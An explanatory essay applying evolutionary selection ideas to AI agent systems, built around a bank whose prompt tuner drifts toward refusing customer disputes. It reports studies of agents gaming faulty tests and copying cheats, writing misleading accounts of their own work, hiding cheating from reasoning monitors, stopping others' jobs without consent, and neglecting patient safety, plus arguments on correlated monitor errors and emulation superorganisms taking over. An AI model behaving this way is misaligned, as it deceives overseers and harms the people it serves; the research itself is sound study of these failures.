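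change in average *z* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) / *w̄* + E(Cov within each group of *w* and *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for an agent that writes notes and 0 for one that does not, *w* is an agent's number of copies, and *w̄* is the average of *w* over all agents. *Z* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w* within one group, here a pair. The first term is selection between groups, which is positive because pairs with more note-writers earn more copies. The second is selection within groups, averaged over all groups. Selection within a mixed pair is negative because the agent that writes no notes gets their benefit without the work of writing them.

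| Relatedness of partners | Effect of selection between pairs | Effect of selection within pairs | Share of note-writers after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random partners) | +1.9 points | −9.6 points | 42.3% |
| 0.5 | +2.9 points | −4.8 points | 48.1% |
| 1 (identical partners) | +3.8 points | 0 | 53.8% |

There is no selection between identical partners, so only the success of the pair counts. This is much of the reason an animal's cells, which all descend from one fertilised egg, work for the body. Cancer starts when mutations make some cells different from the rest.

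An operator can also make selection favour the group without using copies, by changing the selection criterion. If the bank gives both partners the average score of their pair, neither can score higher than the other. The second term is then zero even for random partners, and the share of note-writers grows by 1.9 points per round. The bank's prompt tuner works somewhat like this, because it judges each prompt by the whole system's results. With either method, the agents cooperate to close disputes, and the group that selection favours does not include the customers.

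### Superorganisms made of copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers how far copying could make many components act as one. An emulation is a hypothetical program that mimics a particular human brain well enough to do that person's work. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

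Such a group could save an emulation when it is most alert, run a copy for an hour's work, delete it and start the next job with a fresh copy. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape deletion and so be less productive. The group could also try different training methods on thousands of copies and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. Its members could trust one another, because extensive tests of one saved emulation would reveal the loyalties of all its copies. The group would delete and replace each copy after a short time to keep those loyalties from changing with experience.

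Shulman expects competition to push the wages of emulations down to the cost of the computers they run on. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. They might also be more willing to fight. A war that killed 90 percent of a superorganism's members would be no worse for it than routine deletion, provided it could replace them afterwards. Shulman thinks this could help a single group with bad values take over the world, but that superorganisms could also enforce treaties and stop ruinous competition. He applied the argument to intelligent software more generally in a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

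An emulation might accept deletion because it regards an identical copy as itself, or because it is loyal to a cause, as a soldier can be. Competition rewards emulations that accept deletion, whatever their reason, so the argument does not depend on Hamilton's rule alone.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that creatures with identical values can still coordinate badly, for instance because they know different things. He argues that keeping values the same also has drawbacks. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned back into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved version loses much of that learning, and the version that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson adds that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most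 of the gains Shulman describes, without any need for devotion. He expects many workers to be copies of one highly trained emulation and thinks these copies will coordinate a bit more easily, but he sees no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

Hanson's point about specialisation applies to the bank. An agent for card disputes and an agent for mortgages may run on the same weights, but each is useful because of its own instructions, tools and records. Resetting both to a common state would make them more alike and less useful.

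### Where the step from biology breaks down

Hamilton's rule describes what selection favours, so it applies to AI components only where the number of copies a component leaves affects how later components behave. Thousands of copies of a commercial model may be running at any moment, but they are running because customers pay for them, not because earlier copies helped each other. If two of these copies cooperate, their training and instructions are the more likely reasons.

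Where selection operates, relatedness matters only for traits that vary. If all the agents at the bank use the same weights, selection can act only on their prompts. Two partners whose prompts come from separate branches of the tuner's pool may have prompts no more alike than those of any other two agents. A thousand agents running on one model can therefore have zero relatedness for the trait under selection. If the bank scored them individually, selection would push them to compete as hard as unrelated agents would.

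Copies also diverge without selection when their contexts differ. Agents that keep memories from one case to the next drift apart unless someone resets them, as Shulman suggests doing.

Identical parts tend to act alike, but that doesn't mean they coordinate. Two copies of an agent that each need a meeting room may conflict because both try to book the first one on the list. If a thousand identical agents refuse the same kind of claim, an observer might mistake their shared habit for a policy. To pass the earlier test for agency, the agents as a group would have to find another way to keep payouts down when their usual one was blocked. Identical weights do not by themselves produce that response, though the tuner might.

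### One test covers every copy, and so does one flaw

The practical effects of exact copying are easier to establish than its effects on agency. The clearest benefit is easier testing. If one copy of an agent handles 3,000 randomly chosen disputes without a mistake, the bank can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such disputes is below about 0.1 percent. The same result holds for every other copy with the same instructions, tools and kind of work. The bank would have to run three million tests to learn as much about each of 1,000 human clerks, and the clerks could change afterward, whereas stored weights do not.

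The drawback of exact copying is correlated failure, in which many components fail at once because they share a flaw. Suppose the bank has five reviewers check every refused claim, and each misses 10 percent of wrongful refusals. If the reviewers err independently, the probability that all five miss a given wrongful refusal is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they are identical and respond identically, they all miss the same 10 percent, so the other four catch nothing that the first one missed.

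Language models usually have some randomness in their answers, so identical copies don't always agree. But using several copies only helps catch errors that vary between them. Suppose a model always misses 8 percent of wrongful refusals and misses another 2 percent by chance. Five copies will catch nearly all of the 2 percent and still miss the 8 percent.

### Different models share errors too

The obvious remedy is to use reviewers from different companies. Two large studies from 2025 tested how much this changes.

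*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures.

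Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably poor candidates, so not all of these exclusions were mistakes. The simulation also showed a benefit of sameness. When firms all used the same model and had one job each to fill, the applicants who got jobs were happier with them on average, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

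Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is therefore

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected figure is for independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82 percent of them. If they in fact agree on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Across 130 models, which the researchers compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, similarity rose with capability.

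Both studies relied on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now old. But later work finds the same pattern in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better, and measured how strongly their errors correlated. They convert the average correlation *ρ* among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

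effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The table shows their results for 400 pairs of responses from a standard benchmark.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
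| The eleven models above together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges come from three different companies, yet their errors are the most strongly correlated. If further judges were correlated to the same degree, the effective number of judges could never rise above 1/0.56, or about 1.8, however many the bank used. Hossain and colleagues do not know what causes the correlation among the stronger models, but it hardly changed when they adjusted for how difficult the weaker models had found each pair. This suggests that strong models don't share errors only because the questions they still get wrong are the hardest ones.

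A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The three strong judges had the best majority vote in the table, ahead of the mixed panel of eleven, because each judge was very accurate. On a second set of examples, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 percent against 68.0 percent. The effective number mainly indicates how much confidence to place in the judges' agreement, and people who count every vote as independent evidence will be overconfident.

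Other studies reach similar conclusions on different tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes when they judged how one sentence relates to another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

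People also share errors, but apparently less than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Models from rival companies therefore make similar errors too, and exact copies are only the extreme case. A bank that replaces five copies of one model with five different models will gain something, but much less than it would from five independent reviewers.

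Shared errors can also distort selection. When Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers, each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 percent to 41. If the bank let such a judge decide which agents to keep, it would tend to keep agents that make the same mistakes as the judge. Over many cycles, the system could become more uniform while its scores rose.

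The bank can check for this before it relies on a second reviewer. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of examples with trusted answers. For the bank, these could be a few hundred old disputes that experienced staff have re-examined. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of the wrongful refusals. If their errors are independent, both should miss about 1 percent. With an error correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 6 percent. The bank would then do better to spend the money on a reviewer that makes different mistakes, such as a person or a simple program that checks each refusal against the payment records.

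## What changes when the components can reason?

The bank's AI reviewers may all miss the same wrongful refusals, but unlike genes, they can also read a rule, see that it treats customers badly and tell someone. Reasoning could therefore make an AI tool ecosystem easier to correct, and it could also lead to outcomes that blind selection would never produce. However, some of the order in such systems needs no reasoning, and an experiment on markets gives an idea of how much.

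### A market of random traders

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and asks. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers can bid and sellers can ask at any time, and a trade occurs when a bid reaches the lowest ask or an ask drops to the highest bid. The only restriction on the programs was that no buyer could bid more than the item was worth to it and no seller could ask less than the item cost it. The market achieved close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade.

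A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose one buyer values an item at $10 and another at $6, while one seller has costs of $4 and another has costs of $8. The best outcome is a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $4 seller. It creates a gain of $6 at any price, because the price only determines how they split the gain. If the $10 buyer traded with the $8 seller and the $6 buyer traded with the $4 seller, the total gain would be $4. These pairings are less likely because the $10 buyer can outbid the other buyer and the $4 seller can undercut the other seller. Without the restriction, the $6 buyer might pay the $8 seller $7, and both would lose a dollar.

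Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that refusing to trade at a loss is good sense that Gode and Sunder built into the traders, not a rule of the market. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding money she does not have, but not from paying more than the item is worth to her, because that value is private. Prices also failed to settle with the random programs, where their median standard deviation was 8.53, compared with 1.70 with people. Programs that used past bids and asks to estimate which prices others would accept came close to people, at 1.74, so a little learning was enough to steady prices. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the original result but finds that it depends on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*,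 takes the more moderate view that some market outcomes depend little on traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it.

Even after these corrections, the random traders planned nothing and still produced a nearly efficient allocation. Orderly behavior in a group of AI agents is therefore not, by itself, evidence that any of them intended it or that the group has agency. The random programs follow the same rule whatever happens, and a whole made of such parts probably fails the formal test from Jørgensen and colleagues, however well it allocates goods.

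### Two changes that help only together

Components that can reason can produce new variants by guided variation, meaning they propose changes they predict will work. Its advantage over random mutation is greatest when several changes are useful only in combination.

Suppose the bank's agent could settle more disputes fairly if it asked customers for the name of the shop instead of a transaction number, and if its search tool could look up payments by shop. Asking for the name achieves nothing while the tool cannot use it, and the new search function achieves nothing while nobody asks. If each change arises blindly with probability 0.001 in any new version, both arise together with probability

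0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million trials. With one trial every two hours, the average wait is 228 years. A language model that has read the transcripts can propose both changes in one revision. Even if only one in 20 such proposals works, the average wait is 40 hours.

Blind selection can sometimes find the two changes one at a time. If the first does no harm and later versions keep it, the bank needs an average of about 500 trials for either change to appear and another 1,000 for the other, which takes about four months. But asking for information that the agent can't yet use would probably irritate customers and lower the score, so selection would remove that change before the other appeared. The Darwin Gödel Machine deals with this problem by keeping mediocre agents in an archive, which requires more testing. A component that can foresee that the two changes work together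 can make both at once.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful pairs. A longer form alone does little to help the bank close cases faster, and a rule that closes any case with an incomplete form also does little if the form is short. Together they could speed up closing by turning away many claims. A model trying to raise the score may propose both at once, perhaps with a sensible-sounding reason for each.

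### Present limits of guided variation

How much guided variation helps depends on how often the predictions are right. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a hard test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours. The benchmark was a recent method, invented by humans and unseen by either model, in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and Sol had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

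Neither agent found anything comparable to the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of that method's gain, but its own method slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training also fell short of its result, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out the idea as well as finding it.

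*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a similar result. Agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

Agents get better results where the target is clear. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of a model. Public benchmarks measured success, and each training run took about 30 minutes. On ten such faults, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help.

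Current agents are therefore better at improving a score with known techniques than at finding new ones. This is little reassurance for the bank, because its tuner needs only known techniques to rewrite a form so that fewer people complete it. Agents may also get better at finding new techniques. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment et al., 2026) finds that the relevant capabilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

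### Acting on the criterion before selection begins

A component that can reason may adjust its behavior to meet the selection criterion without waiting for a selection cycle, as the benefits-office manager did by working out what would close files.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured cheating by giving agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone.

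One added sentence changed this by stating that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that received the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that did not receive it and had no earlier work to look at. Nobody had selected these agents for cheating, and their weights were the same. In the bank's earlier example, selection with a 5 percent advantage would need about 90 cycles to take a version from 1 percent to about 44 percent, the share of lone agents that cheated.

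Cheating also spread from agent to agent. In teams of four and 16, each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejected cheats had a weaker effect. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated too.

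Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no label showed whether the system had accepted its code. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

The results do not support describing such a network as a single agent determined to pass the tests, though it might look like one from outside. This was a group failure that spread by contagion, as each agent responded to the code in front of it, which showed it a method that worked and sometimes also that the system tolerated it. Nothing indicates that the network as a whole would look for another method if someone blocked this one. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the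 rule.

Reasoning matters for selection because it lets a trait spread without anyone copying a component. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents adopted the idea without copying the text. If a bank removed every prompt containing a bad line, its agents might still act on that line because they had read one another's cases.

The experiments have limits. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. About 80 percent of the 20,111 agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Four other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

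### Measuring coordination

Agents that can reason may also coordinate deliberately, by predicting what the others will do. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for such coordination in a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk or see one another's guesses, and they do not know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to adjust differently from one another.

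Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The question was whether a group carried information that its members did not carry separately. Two switches that control one lamp are a simple example. The position of either switch alone tells you nothing about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together tell you everything. One of Riedl's measures applies the idea to the group's total error *V* and each agent's guess *X*ₖ:

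*S* = I(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ I(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is positive, the group's present error reveals more about its next error than the sum of what each individual guess reveals. The measure can miss real coordination because it subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it.

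The median of *S* was above zero in all three conditions after corrections for bias. But only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the 5 percent significance test, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups. A separate measure, of how well three agents together predicted the group's next error, was clearly positive only in the groups told to think about others, where the agents took on stable and different roles. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the number.

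More reasoning did not always help. Agents running on Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck in endless loops trying to reconcile their strategy with the confusing feedback. Agents running on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop the total from swinging.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's work as an example of how to check whether a team is more than the sum of its parts. Riedl's work comes closer to showing system-level agency than the other experiments on groups, since it shows that a group can act as an integrated unit when pursuing a target. However, every agent's instructions included that goal, so the group had no goal that its members lacked. Riedl also used only one task. A fuller test for agency would change the hidden number or reverse the feedback during a game and check whether the group still reached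 the target.

### Teams in which nobody checks

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

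The teams made worse choices for patients than single agents did. In each team, a project manager split the work into eight parts, one per coder. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

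Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which occurs when each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They used a language model to check the transcripts for whether anyone had tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Once the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the single agent's average advantage over the team fell from 24 percentage points to four. The link was weaker in the recommender task. The study covered only Claude models.

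A team that repeatedly saves money at patients' expense may seem to have a goal of its own, much as the bank does. One way to test this is to make someone responsible for safety and see whether the team still finds ways to save. One of the remedies gave a coder responsibility for the safety of the whole program and authority to change any file. If the team had been pursuing savings, we would expect the other coders to find them elsewhere. Instead, the average safety score on this task rose to about the single agent's level. That points to neglect, which is a group failure, rather than system-level agency.

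### Sharing a budget

The agents in a team work for the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person while drawing on something they all need. It compared these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using four simulated settings: a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings.

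In the budget setting, between four and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run jobs overnight, but the budget could not cover all the jobs. Each agent learned how important its user's jobs were from the deadlines and consequences in that user's message. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could send messages and 7 percent when they could not. Many agents in large teams never acted. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that did fell from 82 percent in teams of four to 25 percent in teams of 16.

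The GPT and Qwen agents were less passive, and stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, which suggests that a group can become more efficient while becoming less fair.

The agents often failed even when the information they needed had reached at least one of them. At the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments that other patients already held, and sometimes the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls. For 80 percent of the patients that Opus 5's agents failed to book in time in these cases, at least one agent knew every relevant fact by the end. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had usually been sent the key request, but had it in view only about half to two thirds of the time. It had often placed the order before reading its messages.

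These are group failures too, but they are almost the opposite of system-level agency, because the groups could not reliably reach even outcomes that would have suited their members. The random traders, which were programs without any intelligence, captured nearly all the gains in an auction, while capable language models wasted most of a shared budget. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the rules probably explain much of the contrast. An auction lets the buyer who values an item most outbid the others, whereas the shared budget had no rule for ranking one researcher's jobs against another's.

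### Written rules and fault reports

The same experiments provide some of the best evidence for the opposite effect. The researchers changed their agents' behaviour, sometimes dramatically, with a few written sentences, whereas making wolves tamer takes generations of breeding.

At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's teams then did better than the coordinator. In the software queue, giving the agents an order of priority and a leader who cut the least important change helped. For group orders, one of the best remedies was a software check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. In one of Vaid's experiments, also included in the table, an honest agent posted a warning about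 the faulty test in the team's chat.

| Setting | What the researchers added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Opus 5 | Three booking instructions | 70.5% of cases handled well | 95.3% |
| Software queue, Opus 5 | Priority order and a leader who cuts one change | 81% of best value | 97% |
| Failed group orders, Opus 5 | Block on buying with unread messages | 45.5% succeed when rerun | 73.1% |
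| Programming team with one cheater | One warning | 61 of 80 agents cheat | 12 of 80 |
| Programming team with one cheater | Two warnings | 61 of 80 agents cheat | 2 of 80 |

A written rule works better when someone is responsible for it. In the sepsis task, a document setting out the safety requirements raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points over an ordinary team. A safety lead raised it by 26 points, and the two together by 32. The document made agents more cautious in their own work, but it did not make them test the finished program more often. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did group chats.

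Agents can also report that the criterion is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it a cheat that the criterion had accepted. Clerks can do this too, but they may fear for their jobs. The bank can instruct every copy of an agent to speak up.

A report's effect depends on when and where it appears. After a warning in chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the system had already accepted it. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the shared file had almost no effect. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent. Memory also affected cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70 percent of the time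 within the same conversation. Fresh agents that took over with only those agents' notes cheated 39 percent of the time, close to the 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty file.

Selection can also remove the agents that report faults. Honest agents in Vaid's experiments always failed a visible test, so a tuner that kept only the versions that passed would discard all of them in its first cycle. An agent at the bank that questions the evening deadline will close fewer disputes than one that enforces it. The bank can prevent this by counting a justified report as a success, but staff must then judge which reports are justified. Otherwise, the tuner may produce agents that report every difficult case to avoid working on it.

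### Can anyone trust the explanations?

Unlike a mutation, each change a language model proposes can come with a stated reason. If those reasons were accurate and complete, a system would be much easier to oversee.

Owen and Bye found that the agents' write-ups of their own work were often misleading. Both agents in Epoch AI's test repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Their working transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups described the agents' methods in detail but left out that the methods did little or came from earlier work. Most of the statements were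 true, which makes this kind of account harder to catch than a plain falsehood.

In this case the transcripts were more candid than the write-ups, so overseers should read them where they can. But transcripts don't fully record the causes of a decision either. One of Riedl's agents justified a guess near the middle by citing its experience of "corraling cattle or wrangling numbers". The agent invented that experience, though its persona may well have influenced the guess. In the group orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, another Claude model judged that more than half of the Claude teams' runs contained at least one claim about a person that the agent had no basis for, but they had not checked that model's judgments against people's.

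Rewarding or penalising agents for their explanations can make those explanations less reliable. Vaid describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to detect cheating in a model's written reasoning. When they also rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, under strong optimisation it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A bank that scores its agents' explanations, or deletes every prompt whose stated purpose sounds bad, risks selecting for explanations that sound good instead of for good behaviour.

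It is safer to treat an agent's explanation of its own behavior as a hypothesis. Vaid's agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the system had accepted earlier ones. Vaid tested this by showing other agents the identical cheat with a different label. Cheating fell, so acceptance was at least part of the cause. A measurement inside Llama 3.1 8B also supported this conclusion. On a scale from 0 (an agent working alone) to 1 (an agent with explicit permission to cheat), the model's internal state averaged 0.49 after it saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weaker evidence than the label experiments.

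The bank can test its tuner's explanations in the same way. Suppose the tuner's note on the evening-deadline line reads "helps staff find the payment sooner". The bank can run identical agents with and without the line on similar disputes, then check why the extra cases closed. The note was right if customers sent their transaction numbers, but it left out the main effect if most of the cases closed because nobody replied. The test is simple, but somebody has to read the cases, and the tuner writes 12 such notes a day at one revision every two hours.

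## What can logs and version histories reveal?

If the bank has kept the versions that the tuner's notes describe, it doesn't have to rely on the notes. It can run an old prompt months later and observe the results. Microbiologists can likewise test earlier generations of bacteria they have stored, but nobody can do this with dinosaurs or a past civil service.

### Restarting evolution from the freezer

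In 1988, Lenski began an experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, all descended from one clone. Every 500 generations, or about 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The cells survive freezing, so the researchers can thaw an ancestor and let it evolve again.

The bacteria live on a little glucose. Their broth also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* cannot take in when oxygen is present. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the citrate to a recipe from around 1950. The recipe's inventor had added it to make penicillin kill bacteria more efficiently, and later laboratories never took it out. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved a way to use the citrate, although each had produced billions of mutations by then, enough for every simple change to the genome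 to have occurred many times.

On January 25, 2003, a researcher found one flask much cloudier than the others. Cloudiness had always meant contamination, so the laboratory threw the population away, although tests had found no clear sign of a foreign species. In March it restarted the population from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again, and this time the researchers found that the bacteria were growing on citrate. Genetic tests confirmed that they belonged to the experiment. The laboratory could recover this change, the most dramatic in the experiment, only because it had kept the frozen sample.

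Blount, Borland and Lenski then used older samples to date the change. They tested 1,280 clones from seven points in the population's history. None from generation 31,000 or earlier could use citrate, but about 0.5 percent from generation 31,500 could. The trait had existed for about eight months before anyone saw a cloudy flask. Citrate users rose to 19 percent of the population at generation 32,500, then fell to about 1 percent by generation 33,000, probably because a competitor had become better at using glucose. They became dominant only after further mutations made them much better at using citrate.

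It was harder to explain why the trait had taken so long to appear. It might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time. Bacteria from any period should then be equally likely to evolve it again. If an earlier mutation had instead made the trait more likely to evolve, bacteria from later periods should evolve it again more often.

The researchers tested this in three experiments, published in 2008. In the first, they restarted 72 populations from twelve points in the past and let them evolve under the original conditions for about 3,700 generations, which takes a year and a half. In the second, they spread cells on 340 plates with citrate as the only food and waited 59 days. The third was a larger version of the second, with 2,800 cultures and about 40 trillion cells. The table gives the number of restarts that produced citrate users.

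| Age of the thawed bacteria | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| Generation 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 |
| Generation 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |

There were only 17 successes, but none came from before generation 20,000. If age made no difference, successes as late as these would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time in the first experiment, less than 0.1 percent in the second, about 8 percent in the third, and less than 0.01 percent in all three combined. History had therefore mattered, and at least one important change had happened by generation 20,000, more than four years before the trait appeared.

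The replays did not identify that change, and citrate users appeared too rarely for more replays to realistically do so. Genome sequencing had already revealed the final step, in which a duplicated stretch of DNA placed the gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that works when oxygen is present. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) used a more direct test. They built a copy of this arrangement into preserved bacteria from many periods and measured whether it helped them.

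The arrangement raised fitness by 2.4 percent in the strain where the trait had evolved, and probably by about 1 percent in the original ancestor. But it was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from other points in the population's history, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20 percent. Leon and colleagues conclude that early citrate users lost out to competitors with more valuable mutations. Some of the population then evolved in a way that made the arrangement harmful, and the trait succeeded only after later mutations had made the arrangement useful again and competition had slowed. The replays alone were also compatible with a simpler explanation, a single preparatory mutation.

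Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question how much the long wait for citrate users reveals about historical contingency. They had earlier obtained citrate users far sooner by selecting for them directly. Both results can be right, because a replay shows what was likely under its own conditions. For the bank, those conditions include the selection criterion. A prompt that drifts towards refusals when the score counts closed cases may not do so when the score counts satisfied customers.

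### A history with no gaps

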